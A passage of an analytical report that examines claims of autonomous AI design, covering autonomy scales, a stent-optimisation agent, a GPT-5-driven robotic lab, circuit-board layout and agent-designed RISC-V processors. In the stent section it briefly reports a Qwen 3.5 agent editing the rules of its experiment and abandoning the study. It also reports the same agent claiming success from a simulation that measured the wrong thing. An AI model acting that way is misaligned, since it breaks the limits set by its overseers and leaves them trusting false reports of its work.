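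Even without a unit of intelligence, the ratio can still rank two systems when either the human input or the result is the same for both. If both receive the same specification, harness and evaluator, the one that produces the better design has the higher ratio. If both reach the same result but only one needs the shape of the solution as a hint, the other has the higher ratio.

### Scales of autonomy

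Many developers now describe their systems by level of autonomy. Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank made for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The levels of driving automation are the best-known descendant of that scale.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver, who only clears obstacles and approves consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs but can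 influence the agent only through an emergency off-switch.

They treat autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from capability. A very capable agent is at a low level if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run at level 5 on a simple task. This separation is helpful for judging claims about unsupervised design because a level 5 label is no evidence of ability.

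The level also leaves out everything before and after the run. If nobody could step in during the battery run, it was at level 5, and would still have been if the specification had described the winning charging profile in detail.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose an *assisted evaluation* to find an agent's level by experiment. The agent first attempts the tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a set threshold. If it fails, a user joins in, at first only giving approvals, then advice, and becomes more involved in each round until the agent passes. The result is the least human involvement with which the agent succeeded. This is close to the experiment recommended above, in which someone removes the human input and repeats the run.

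A single attempt at each level would be misleading, though. Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 30% of the time, whether or not the user helps. It has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of failing alone and then passing in the next round, and an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of passing at least once in five rounds. Its level would depend on luck, so each round needs several repetitions.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang want outside bodies to certify that an agent operates no higher than a given level of autonomy, so that others can judge the risk of using it. Someone who claims unsupervised design must instead show that the agent received no more than a certain amount of help. Developers making that claim have a reason to leave out some of the points at which the agent consulted a person, while those seeking a certificate have a reason to report them all.

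Google DeepMind has proposed rating mathematical results on two axes. One axis is autonomy, categorized as "primarily human", "human-AI collaboration" or "essentially autonomous". The other is novelty, rated from 0 (negligible) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). Feng, Trinh and colleagues rate the eigenweights paper "essentially autonomous" and level 2 (publishable research). They rate three of Aletheia's solutions to open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős at level 0 and a fourth at level 1. None of the team's results reaches level 3.

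The second axis would be just as useful in engineering, where an agent might design a trivial part alone. But three categories convey little about the human role. The Erdős results came from a trial on 700 problems. Aletheia returned 212 answers that it rated as potentially correct, and mathematicians then spent weeks sorting them. Of the 200 answers they could grade, 63 were technically correct and only 13 addressed the question as Erdős meant it. In some cases people also corrected minor inaccuracies. The label "essentially autonomous" describes how Aletheia found the four solutions but omits the work people did to pick them out from the other answers.

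For this reason the team also proposes "human-AI interaction cards", short documents that accompany a result and make public the exchange between people and the AI system. The cards are the more valuable half of the proposal because they can record details that a category has to leave out.

Other scales use the same numbers for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that some scales are based on how well the agent performs, some on the agent's role and others on the user's role. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) numbers its five levels from 0, so its fourth level is AL3. Level names can also mislead. One scale uses "consultant" for an AI system that people call on when they want help, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang's uses it for the person.

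| Scale | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | The user clears obstacles and approves consequential actions | The user can only watch or switch the agent off |
| *The Agentic Researcher* | The agent works for hours or days; the researcher reviews its progress and adjusts the plan | None; level 4 is the highest |
| *ZGCM-1* | The AI plans and iterates within objectives that people set | The AI also identifies the objectives |

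*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, treats human course correction as integral to its highest level. On the user-role scale, the same behaviour would be level 3. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on the development of a language model, rates each task separately. Its contributors put experiments and deployment as high as level 4, but the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm at level 2. A single level for the whole project would have hidden the lower rating for design, which is the concern here.

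### The levels that chip-software vendors claim

In June 2026 Cadence, one of the three main vendors of chip-design software, announced that its ChipStack agent had reached "Level 5 autonomy". Electronic Specifier's *Industry's first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer* (2026) reports that the agent does complex design and verification work independently, while engineers can "inspect, guide and collaborate as needed". At level 5 of the user-role scale, the user can only switch the agent off, so an agent that engineers can guide is not at that level.

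Rob Knoth, a senior group director at Cadence, narrowed the claim. In Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026), he calls the demonstration "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and puts most of the company's agent technology at "advanced Level 4".

Its competitor Synopsys said in March that its workflow from specification to RTL, the code that describes a chip's logic, had reached L4. It now claims L5 capabilities for its agents that work on long tasks. It also says that human engineers "will and must always be in the loop", and one of its executives told Tom's Hardware that people will still control the crucial approval checkpoints. Because a person would still approve the important steps, the claimed L5 looks like level 4 on the user-role scale. The third large vendor, Siemens, does not number its levels.

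Level 5 means different things at Cadence and Synopsys, because their ladders measure different kinds of progress. Cadence's ladder runs from optimisation software through chatbots, reasoning models and agentic workflows to a system that goes from specification to verification "with minimal human intervention". The Synopsys ladder starts with a single agent on a single design step, adds more agents and more complex work, and ends with agents that make decisions autonomously. Tom's Hardware calls the ladders "a form of marketing scaffolding", and neither company has published a test that an outsider could run to confirm a level.

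The vendors' speed figures do not measure the human contribution. Cadence claims that one validation loop fell from five weeks to less than a day, a speedup of over 40 times. Synopsys claims that its tools reach validated RTL up to 50 times faster with agents than without them. Its customer Fujitsu reports a productivity gain of 10% to 30% in writing RTL code. The first two figures measure elapsed time, much of which may have been computing time or waiting, since software already automated parts of these loops. They do not show how many hours engineers spent preparing the work and checking the results.

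### A record for one bracket

A record of human input can fit on one page. The example below is for an imaginary project in which an agent designs an aluminium bracket to hold a pump. Its rows are the six decisions that someone has to make in any design project.

The heading of the record lists all five runs. The engineer stopped the first after 12 tests because the agent had thinned a wall to 1 mm, which the workshop could not machine. She added a minimum thickness to the specification and started four new runs of 60 tests each. The bracket came from the third of these.

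| Decision | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Engineer writes the specification: carry 500 N, bend less than 0.5 mm, weigh as little as possible (3 h) | None | None |
| What may change | Engineer fixes the alloy, bolt holes and 3 mm minimum thickness, and draws a solid starting bracket (2 h) | None | Engineer redraws two inner corners that the workshop cannot cut (2 h) |
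| The evaluator | Engineer builds a stress simulation and checks it by hand calculation (16 h) | None | Technician loads the finished bracket on a test rig (4 h) |
| The next candidate | Developer writes the harness and a prompt that suggests ribs (8 h) | None | None |
| When to stop | Developer sets a budget of 60 tests (0.5 h) | None | None |
| Which result to keep | Developer writes a rule: keep the lightest feasible design (0.5 h) | None | Engineer compares the results of the four runs and picks one (2 h) |
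| **Total** | **30 h** | **0 h** | **8 h** |

How autonomous the work appears depends on which columns are counted. Based on the middle column alone, the run can be called autonomous, because the agent proposed 60 designs without human input. Adding the first column shows that the agent searched inside a loop that people built, which is claim 1, the weakest of the three claims. With the last column included, the bracket is the product of an assisted project, because a person chose it from four candidates and then changed its shape.

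All three descriptions are accurate, but only the last applies to the metal part. No run produced those two corners, and the load test was done on the repaired design. The repair also shows that the specification was incomplete, because it did not include which corners the workshop can cut, and the agent had no way of finding out.

The hours are equally open to interpretation. If the same engineer would need 40 hours to design the bracket herself, including 16 to build the same simulation, then the agent project, which took 38 hours, saved 5%. For a series of ten similar brackets, both methods can reuse the simulation, and the agent project can also reuse the harness. By the formula above, each bracket then takes 24/10 + 14 = 16.4 hours with the agent and 16/10 + 24 = 25.6 hours without it, a saving of 36%.

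The prompt suggested ribs, so if the winning bracket has them, the developer may have supplied its main idea. Running the agent four more times without that suggestion would help to settle the matter. If the agent still adds ribs, the suggestion was probably unnecessary.

### Does a human-built evaluator disqualify the claim?

Building the stress simulation took more than half of the preparation time in the bracket project. A critic could argue that whoever built it did the real engineering and that the agent only searched for designs that scored well.

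The usual defence of human-built evaluators is that human engineers also receive their tests from others. A wing designer still gets credit for her design if she tests it in a wind tunnel that someone else built. Koza and Poli describe the fitness measure as the main way of telling the system what the problem requires, so forbidding human-built evaluators would come close to forbidding people to tell the agent what they want. A human-built evaluator also keeps the agent from setting itself an easy test.

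But building the test is often the hard part, and a score can include judgments that a wind tunnel leaves to the designer. A tunnel measures forces, and the designer has to decide how much drag to accept for a given amount of lift. Koza's filter score already specified how serious each deviation was, and NASA's fitness function specified how to combine gain and reflected signal. An engineer can also doubt her test rig and ask for another, whereas an agent with a fixed evaluator can only look for designs that score well on it.

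On balance, claims 1 and 2 about unsupervised design can still hold when people built the evaluator. Only claim 3 is ruled out, because it requires the system to set up its own tests. How much credit the agent deserves under the first two claims depends on the evaluator. A general tool that existed before the task, such as a standard circuit simulator, contains little information about the solution. But a score that people wrote for this one design, and perhaps adjusted after seeing early runs fail, may contain many of their design decisions.

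Tom's Hardware reports that Synopsys's chip-design agents write some of their own tests for the blocks of a chip, while established simulation and verification software runs them. When an agent writes its own tests, it deserves more of the credit relative to the human engineers, but an independent check becomes more important.

A practical way to judge how much people contributed is to change the task and see what they have to rebuild. If the engineer can give the agent a new load and new bolt positions without changing the simulation, her 16 hours went into building a reusable tool. NASA's team, by contrast, had to revise its fitness function when the satellites' orbit changed.

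## What has been shown for physical parts and laboratory experiments?

Physical designs are slow to test. A realistic simulation of a metal part can take hours, and a biology experiment needs materials, machines and someone to load them. An agent must either make good use of a few tests or work in a laboratory that can run thousands. Starostina and colleagues took the first approach when they had an agent redesign a stent, which is probably the best-documented case for a physical part.

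### Fifteen simulations of a stent

The stent is made of magnesium, and its wall is a pattern of zigzag struts. A balloon opens it inside a narrowed blood vessel by bending the struts apart. The metal deforms most in the bends, called crowns. Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but it stretches much less before breaking than the metals used in permanent stents, so whether the stent breaks when it is opened depends largely on the strain in the crowns.

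The researchers scored each design by *Q*, the 90th percentile of strain (how much the metal had permanently deformed) across the stent's 60 crowns. Only six crowns are more strained than *Q*, so an agent can't lower it much by fixing one bad spot. The original stent had a *Q* of 0.1604. A feasible redesign had to stay as wide inside as the original after the balloon was removed, shorten no more than the original as it opened, and use no more metal, with small tolerances for width and shortening.

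The agent, built on GPT-6 Astra, changed the stent by writing short files of numbers. People had prepared a *parametrisation*, which lists the features of a part that can change and the range allowed for each. The list had about 1,650 values, from one that set the width of all the struts to one that set the size of a small bump on the edge of one crown. Other software turned each file into a 3D model and simulated the stent opening, which took about two hours.

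The limit was 15 simulations, including one of the original design. The agent could submit up to three designs at a time, giving its reasons and predicted results for each. It then received the strain in every crown and could write its own programs to analyse the full simulation data.

Before the first call to the model, Starostina and colleagues recorded the instructions, limits, budget and the questions they wanted the run to answer. Nobody intervened during the session. The agent's thirteenth design reduced *Q* by 32%, to 0.1085. The agent then tested a fourteenth, which was slightly worse, and submitted the thirteenth. The model calls cost US$19.44, and the simulations were spread over 35 hours. When the researchers rebuilt and remeshed the submitted design, *Q* was 0.1088 and the design still met every limit.

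### What the iterations added

Three quarters of the improvement came from the first round, when the agent submitted three quite different designs before it had tested any of its own. One had much longer legs (the straight sections between crowns) and lowered *Q* by 15%. Another had wider crown tips and shorter legs, and made *Q* worse. The last reshaped the edges of every crown and lowered *Q* by 24%. The agent had studied the original design's results, but it achieved this 24% reduction without revising a design of its own.

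The reshaped stent, however, shortened by 1.44 mm as it opened, exceeding the agent's limit of 1.36 mm. Starostina and colleagues count the design as valid only under a looser limit, which they use for comparing methods because rebuilding the same stent can change its shortening by more than the tolerance. Under the agent's limit, all three designs failed, and after the first round the agent had nothing better than the original.

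The agent's next steps are the best evidence of iteration in the study. The long-legged stent had shortened less than the original but ended up too narrow inside, while the reshaped stent had a little width to spare but shortened too much. In the middle rounds the agent kept the reshaped crowns and lengthened the legs, by 13% and then by 21%. The final stent shortens by only 1.20 mm and has a lower *Q* than any design from the first round. It clears the width limit by 0.003 mm, so the agent had used nearly all of the spare width.

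In the last two rounds, the agent moved no crown edge by more than 0.04 mm, which is too little to change *Q* by more than the noise of about 0.004. The agent had a tool for ending the session early but used its whole budget.

The later rounds increased the reduction from 24% to 32% and brought the design back within its limits. It is unclear how much of this improvement required feedback, because the experiments did not include best-of-*n*. Three first attempts were enough to reach 24%, so eleven more independent attempts might have gone further, and some might have met the shortening limit.

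The closest thing to a one-shot control comes from earlier pilot sessions, in which GPT-6 Astra saw the original's results and, without tools, proposed a single design that lowered *Q* by 7.5%. It could change far fewer features at that stage, so the gap between 7.5% and 32% reflects the additional features and the tools as well as the iterations.

The agent's predictions of *Q* improved during the run, with errors falling from between 0.010 and 0.020 in the first round to at most 0.0035 from the fourth round on. Starostina and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was learning from the results. That is probably part of the explanation, but the later designs were also more similar to ones the agent had already tested, which made them easier to predict.

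The shuffled-results control gives firmer evidence that the agent read its results. The researchers restarted the run after the first round with the strains shuffled between crowns, and the agent picked the crowns it expected to be most strained. Of its 18 picks, 14 were among the five worst crowns in the shuffled data, and only one was among the five worst in the true data. When the agent was given the true data, 12 of its 18 picks were among the worst five.

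The researchers also restarted the run just before the winning design, when the agent was correcting single crowns. Both continuations that received true results targeted the most strained crowns, while neither of those that received shuffled results did. These corrections were too small to change *Q* measurably, so the control shows that the agent used crown-by-crown results, but at a point where they hardly affected the outcome. The agent seems to have made the more valuable change, lengthening the legs, because a design broke the limit on shortening. Shortening is a single figure for the whole stent, so shuffling the results among crowns doesn't change it.

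### Tosca and two smaller problems

Starostina and colleagues also optimized the stent with Tosca, a commercial program that reshapes a part by moving points on its surface mesh, here about 17,600 of them. With the same 15 simulations and the same starting design, Tosca lowered *Q* by 10% by its third simulation, then made no further improvement. Tosca was minimizing the peak stress on the surfaces it was allowed to move, and that stress kept falling, but strain built up next to those surfaces, in patches the researchers had excluded from reshaping.

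Tosca did better when the researchers started it from the one-shot design from the pilot sessions, which had struts of uniform width. It lowered *Q* by a further 14%, or 12% when they measured both designs on fresh meshes. That put *Q* 20% below its value for the original design. Tosca can refine a design, but it cannot change proportions such as leg length, and the original's proportions needed to change first.

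The comparison favours the agent in some respects, because the agent was given *Q* and every limit, whereas Tosca optimised a substitute for *Q* and was not given the limits on width and shortening. The researchers tried two set-ups closer to *Q*, but neither produced a better design than the original stent in the simulations it ran. They accept that an expert might well succeed with a different set-up. No engineer attempted the stent on the same budget, so the 32% cannot be compared with a human result.

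The agents' lead is narrower on two smaller problems. One is the plate with a hole mentioned earlier, an example that comes with Tosca, where the aim is to lower the peak stress. The other is a single crown with four values to set. With so few values, Bayesian optimisation, the kind of classical optimiser that Gupta and colleagues ran on gene data, can search the full range of designs.

| Problem | Values to set | Improvement by agents | Improvement by the strongest rival |
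|---|---|---|---|
| Stent | About 1,650 | 32% (one run) | Tosca: 10% from the same start |
| Plate with a hole | Up to 26 | 27–47% (12 runs with four models) | Tosca: 36% |
| Single crown | 4 | 10–22% (nine complete sessions) | Bayesian optimisation: 9–15% (five runs) |

Nine of the twelve runs on the plate beat Tosca, including every run with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. All twelve improved on the original round hole by at least 27%. This makes the plate better evidence of reliability than the stent, although it is a much easier problem.

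The crown results depend more on luck. Before running the rival methods, the researchers decided to count a model as better only if it beat the median Bayesian run in at least two of its three sessions. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro met this standard. GPT-6 Astra had only one session, in which it lowered the strain by 19%.

Eleven of the twenty crown sessions did not finish. Ten ended early because they reached a spending cap or the model returned empty replies, and none of those ten improved the crown by more than about 6%. Some caps were very low, so these failures partly reflect the budget. In the eleventh, a Qwen 3.5 agent accepted a false objection from its own reviewing component, edited the rules of the experiment and abandoned the study, which is a more worrying failure for unsupervised use.

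Starostina and colleagues conclude that agents have the advantage when there are more values to set than tests to run. They add that the three problems differ in other ways, so this is only a pattern in three cases. The figure of 1,650 also overstates how complicated the agent's stent designs were. In most of them, whole families of crowns shared one shape, so 27 to 40 values are enough to describe such a design. A classical optimiser could work with that few values, but a person would first have to choose which ones to include, a choice the agent made itself.

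### What people had prepared

People wrote the stent's simulation, objective, limits and parametrisation, which is the list of things the agent could change. Starostina and colleagues say that the parametrisation takes the most work for a new part. The agent in the clean run saw no messages or results from the pilot sessions, but a lesson from them reached it through the parametrisation. During those sessions, the agent had edited crowns one by one and then asked for "localized, smoothly blended shoulder reinforcement", so people added the bumps on the crown edges to the parametrisation. The best design in the clean run's first round relied on those bumps.

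This is stronger evidence against the clean run's independence than against the agent's ability, because an agent had asked for the bumps. Noticing that the available changes are too limited is part of setting up a design problem. But people decided whether to grant the request, and wrote and tested the geometry code.

The researchers deliberately did not give the agent control of the simulation. In a separate experiment, they gave six models a plain description of a metal bar that should stretch as little as possible, and each model had to write the whole study, including the simulation, the objective and the limits. Five of the six wrote a working study in most of their sessions, and nine of the ten working studies found the known best shape, a uniform bar. Qwen 3.5 succeeded in one session of nine. In three others it accepted a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, for example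 one with a pulling force of zero, and reported success. The experiment provides some evidence for claim 3, but a model could easily know the answer from its training.

The simulation used in the stent run covers only the stent's opening. The researchers had the design checked independently in Dirk Steglich's more detailed model, which the agent never saw. That model also includes *crimping*, in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon, and gradual damage to the metal. It takes 17 to 39 hours per run and uses the properties of a different magnesium alloy. In this model, the agent's design had 14% less crown strain than the original, compared with 25% less in the simpler model. Damage at its worst spot was 63% lower. Other measures got worse. The share of the metal in which tiny voids had begun to merge rose from 7.0% to 8.6%, and crimping took about 16% more force.

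That is a good independent check, but it tested a design from the pilot sessions rather than the winner of the clean run. The pilot design narrows the struts from 0.96 mm to 0.78 mm, while the winner keeps roughly the original strut width and has longer legs. The check makes it more believable that designs that score better in the simpler model are real improvements, but it does not confirm the 32% figure. The team did not make a stent from either design.

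The stent study supports claim 1, but only in simulation and with one clean run. The pilot sessions, which reached 26%, suggest that the result was not a fluke. The study also supports half of claim 2. The agent decided to compare different concepts before refining one, chose how many designs to submit in each round, and picked its final design, but people had set the budget and the agent spent all of it.

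### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

Unlike a simulated stent, laboratory materials can spill, clog or spoil. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a loop with real experiments. OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston. The task was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals instead of in living cells. The mixture contains DNA that encodes the protein, lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and many cheaper ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids. The test protein glows, so a machine can measure how much each mixture has made.

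GPT-5 designed plates of small wells, each plate holding 78 mixtures in four copies. Software rejected any design the robots could not carry out. The robots prepared and measured the accepted plates, and GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next batch. The project went through six steps in six months.

| Step | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
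| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted stock solutions so that the robots dispensed them more accurately |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change reported |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Introduced a new DNA template and better lysate; gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools, more data and a paper on the best existing mixture |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported |
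| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Scored GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by experts |

The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best earlier mixture, which another group had published in 2025. The new mixture also yielded 27% more protein, 3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents the result as a new state of the art and attributes it to rounds of closed-loop experimentation.

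The experiments were real, and the best mixtures still performed well when people retested them by hand in larger tubes. It is much less certain that GPT-5's iterations caused the improvement. The largest gain came in Step 3, when people changed the DNA, the lysate, and the model's tools, data and reading material all at once, so nobody can now separate the effects of those changes. Step 4 is more informative because the approach stayed much the same, and the cost still fell while the yield rose. But Step 4 also tested over a thousand more mixtures than Step 3, so luck may explain part of the gain.

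The figures for the earlier mixture come from the paper that introduced it. Smith and colleagues did not report remaking that mixture with Ginkgo's improved lysate and DNA, a test that would have shown how much of the gain came from the recipe.

A litre of the new mixture costs about $1,283 (422 × 3.04), compared with $1,676 for the old one. By the reported costs, cheaper ingredients account for only about $65 of the $393 difference. The rest comes from using less DNA and less lysate, which makes up 25% of the volume instead of 30%. The laboratory's standard procedure added the same amount of both to every reaction, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose either reduction. Still, the mixture must be a good one to yield more protein from less lysate and DNA, and GPT-5 did design the rest of the recipe.

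The model also deserves credit for the ingredients it requested. Before anyone showed it the earlier group's paper, it had proposed several of the substances that made that group's mixture cheap, including ribose and potassium phosphate. It listed more than 20 ingredients, people bought the ones they could find, and several of those ended up in the best mixtures. As with the stent, the model widened its own options by asking for things that people then supplied.

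The study tested about 28,000 mixtures over the six steps. A classical optimiser, or even random choice among sensible recipes, would probably have found improvements with that many attempts. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with either, an omission that matters even more here than it did for the stent. They all work or have worked for the two companies, which also funded the study.

The project had many interventions, as this report defines them. Among the project's limitations, OpenAI lists human oversight of reagent handling and of improvements to the laboratory procedure, and the result's restriction to one protein and one system. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, the mixture produced six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory test.

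The experiment therefore supports only part of claim 1. GPT-5 proposed mixtures over several rounds of real tests, and some of them were very good. But it did not work unsupervised, because people repeatedly changed what it was working with between the first plate and the choice of the winning mixture. The results do show that language models can write experiments a robot can execute. Smith and colleagues found serious errors in only two of the 480 plates.

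### A computer that people helped to lay out

In Quilter's *Project Speedrun*, the software worked less independently but produced a finished product. Quilter sells software that lays out circuit boards, deciding where the components go and how copper tracks connect them. In 2025 it used this software to lay out a small computer with 843 components on two boards. A commercial manufacturer made the boards, and the first version of the computer ran Linux.

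The software returns ranked layouts that satisfy constraints set by people, so it resembles a classical optimiser more than an agent in the sense used here. According to Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), the team also started from a complete computer design published by the chip company NXP, kept its circuit diagram and redid only the layout.

The headline figure is that 38.5 hours of human work replaced 428. The 428 hours is an estimate that professional designers quoted for laying out both boards by hand. Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that engineers spent the 38.5 hours correcting the layouts after the software had finished, with 12 hours on the main board and 26.5 on the smaller board that carries the processor and memory. They spent much of that time enlarging the copper areas that carry power and adjusting track lengths, because the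 software did not yet account for the delay a signal picks up when it passes between layers.

The 38.5 hours do not include preparation, although Quilter's *Design Files* calls them "end-to-end". Before the software ran, people converted NXP's files to another format, marked the tracks that needed special treatment, fixed the positions of the connectors and drew a floor plan for the main board. Quilter does not say how long any of this took. The apparent saving of 91% is therefore an upper limit, if the quote of 428 hours was accurate.

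People contributed even more to the processor board. Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that people took the position of every component from the original design and drew the most delicate tracks around the main chips by hand. The software's early attempts completed only 60% to 70% of the connections. Developers then ran it every night and improved its algorithms between runs until it completed 98.7%. The layout improved over many rounds, but it was the developers who responded to the results by revising the software.

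The main board is a better case. The software positioned more than 500 components on it and completed 98.4% of the connections in about 27 hours, but people still chose which layout to build. They rejected one with slightly more connections complete because its tracks were so fine that fewer manufacturers could have made it. Nobody had written this sensible engineering criterion into the software's objective.

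The main board supports claim 1 for the automated part of the work, with a person making the final choice and corrections. The processor board does not support claim 1 even for the automated part, because people kept changing the software while they worked on the board. The working computer is a stronger test than any simulation of the stent, but it tested the boards after engineers had corrected them. Unusually, outsiders can see those corrections, because Quilter has released the files the software received for each board, the files it returned and the files the manufacturer built from.

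## What has been shown for chips and software?

Quilter's software laid out circuit boards around chips that other companies had designed. Designing a chip takes more steps, but nearly all of them happen on a computer, where an agent can carry them out and test the result.

Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast it must run and how much power and area it may use. Engineers write the chip's logic as RTL code and simulate it to find mistakes. This stage, called verification, often accounts for more than half of a project's spending, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). A program then translates the RTL into logic gates, and other programs place the gates on the chip's surface and run wires between them. Timing analysis shows whether every signal arrives within one clock cycle. If some arrive late, engineers adjust the layout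 or change the RTL. The finished layout is then ready to be sent for manufacturing, a step called tape-out.

Agents are well suited to designing chips and software because many of the tests are fast, cheap to run and exact. Each simulation of the stent took two hours and its result varied slightly with the mesh, whereas a test of a processor can be much more exact. For example, RISC-V is an open standard that lists the instructions a processor must understand, and a free program called Spike simulates a correct RISC-V processor. An engineer can run the same software on Spike and on a new design, compare them instruction by instruction, and find the exact point where they differ.

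Such a loop can also cost very little. The nine agent runs in *Infinity Machine* (2026), which redesigned a small block of multipliers to use less energy, cost $11 in total. The agents could rewrite the block's logic freely but had to keep its connections and speed. The operator's evaluator took every candidate through layout and wiring before calculating its energy use.

Only a chip's logic can be checked exactly. Its speed and power use are estimates until someone manufactures it. Testing the logic also takes a lot of computing as designs grow. Electronic Specifier reports that thousands of engineers at Nvidia use billions of hours of computing a year to verify their designs.

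### A processor from 219 words

In March 2026 Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor reported that their agent, Design Conductor, had taken a processor from a written specification to a finished layout in 12 hours, fully autonomously. The processor, VerCore, runs at 1.48 GHz in simulation, and they compare its speed on the CoreMark benchmark to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. They believe no agent had built a complete processor in this way before.

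*Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* describes an earlier AI method that designed a RISC-V processor, Enlightenment-1. A learning procedure worked out the processor's logic within five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The design went to tape-out, and the chip runs Linux. The procedure did not involve an agent that reads a specification and chooses its next step.

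Verkor's specification was a 219-word requirements document in which people made many of the design decisions. They asked for a simple five-stage pipeline that starts at most one instruction per clock tick and keeps the instructions in order. They chose the instruction set, the connections to memory, and how to build the registers, the small stores that hold the numbers in use. They limited the average time per instruction to 1.5 ticks, and they told the agent which layout tools to use and to test its design against Spike. *An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the full text, which also names the manufacturing process as ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs.

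The agent was to get the highest possible CoreMark score and aim for a clock rate of 1.6 GHz. Krishna and colleagues write that VerCore meets timing at 1.48 GHz, which is 7.5% below that rate. Every working design meets timing at some speed, so this alone doesn't show that the agent succeeded. The shortfall doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed either, because the clock rate was only a means to a good score. But the document set no target score, so there is no threshold for calling the run a success.

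Krishna and colleagues describe the document as the only actual user input, but the agent also had Spike, the RISC-V manuals and a compiler. Verkor's harness includes a knowledge base about chip design, whose contents the company has not published. The agent's notes also refer to a file called cache_model.v, which defines how the processor communicates with memory. Krishna and colleagues do not say whether the agent wrote this file or was given it.

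Verkor's team also wrote some of the 219 words after watching the agent fail. Without the limit of 1.5 ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much more slowly. When given the limit, it added a counter to its tests and made sure the design met it. The team could only have learned this from other runs, and they do not report how many there were. The engineer in the bracket example similarly learned from an abandoned run that she needed a minimum thickness.

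### How Design Conductor handled failures

The agent first wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then built each module with its own tests, and finally compared the whole processor with Spike. One bug it found involved jump instructions, which tell the processor to continue elsewhere in the program. By the time the processor jumps, the pipeline has already fetched the next instruction in line and has to discard it, but VerCore executed it. In Spike, the third result went into register 2, while VerCore put a different number into register 5. The agent converted the recorded signals into a table, wrote a short Python script to find the first mismatch, and traced the error to the logic that should have discarded the instruction.

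Once the test programs passed, the agent worked on speed. Its first versions of *forwarding*, a shortcut that passes a result directly to the next instruction that needs it, often made some signals travel too far within one tick. The agent found the problem only in the timing results, then fixed it. It also took several complete variants through to a finished layout, some losing one tick after a branch and others two. It concluded that the one-tick version's longer critical path was acceptable.

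In these episodes, the agent responded to its tests but also did some unnecessary work. When one version missed its timing, the agent began a major restructuring of the pipeline before looking for a simpler cause. Another time, it reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make a shorter signal path, which is wrong because RTL describes circuits that all operate at once. The agent eventually corrected such errors using the timing reports. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will still need to guide the system. They estimate that a production-ready chip would take five to ten experts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*.

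The team ended the run after the agent had used a certain number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The agent did not decide when to stop and could have continued indefinitely. The team does not report how many tokens it used to design VerCore. Tom's Hardware puts the number at "many tens of billions of tokens", but Krishna and colleagues use that phrase to describe how long Design Conductor must be able to keep making progress.

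Nobody has manufactured VerCore. Tom's Hardware calls this a limitation of all AI-designed chips, but Enlightenment-1 was manufactured. The agent's tests against Spike are good evidence that the logic is right, but they are not an independent check, because the agent wrote them and used them throughout. Krishna and colleagues report no test held back until the end.

### A similar processor for ten dollars

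In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu, an independent researcher, tested whether one person could get a similar result with publicly available models. He used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and occasionally Claude Opus 4.6, on an ordinary workstation. For each of four runs, he wrote a specification of 50 to 100 lines and then left the agent alone. The runs took 2 hours 34 minutes altogether and would have cost $9.80 at public prices.

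The first two runs produced a basic processor and a five-stage one, both laid out for an older manufacturing process with a target of 100 MHz. In the third run, the agent laid out the five-stage processor's unchanged code for ASAP7. Hsu had allowed up to eight attempts to meet a clock period of 676 picoseconds, equivalent to Verkor's 1.48 GHz. The first attempt met it with a layout that could run at 1.50 GHz.

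Hsu's processor is the closest thing to a control for Design Conductor, although Hsu did not intend it as one. If code written for a 100 MHz clock reaches 1.50 GHz on ASAP7 without any revisions for speed, then VerCore's clock rate is no evidence that its agent's revisions for speed were useful. Design Conductor's iterations may still have helped VerCore do more work per tick. Unlike Hsu's processor, VerCore can multiply, and it can lose only one tick after a branch instead of two. Comparing CoreMark scores could confirm a gain in work per tick, but Hsu does not report a score.

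In the fourth run, Hsu asked for a clock period of 640 picoseconds and did not allow changes to the code. The layout missed the target by less than 7 picoseconds. Hsu traced the problem to the forwarding logic and concluded that going faster would require restructuring it. Verkor's target of 1.6 GHz corresponds to a clock period of 625 picoseconds. Design Conductor also missed its target, although it was allowed to restructure its code and did so.

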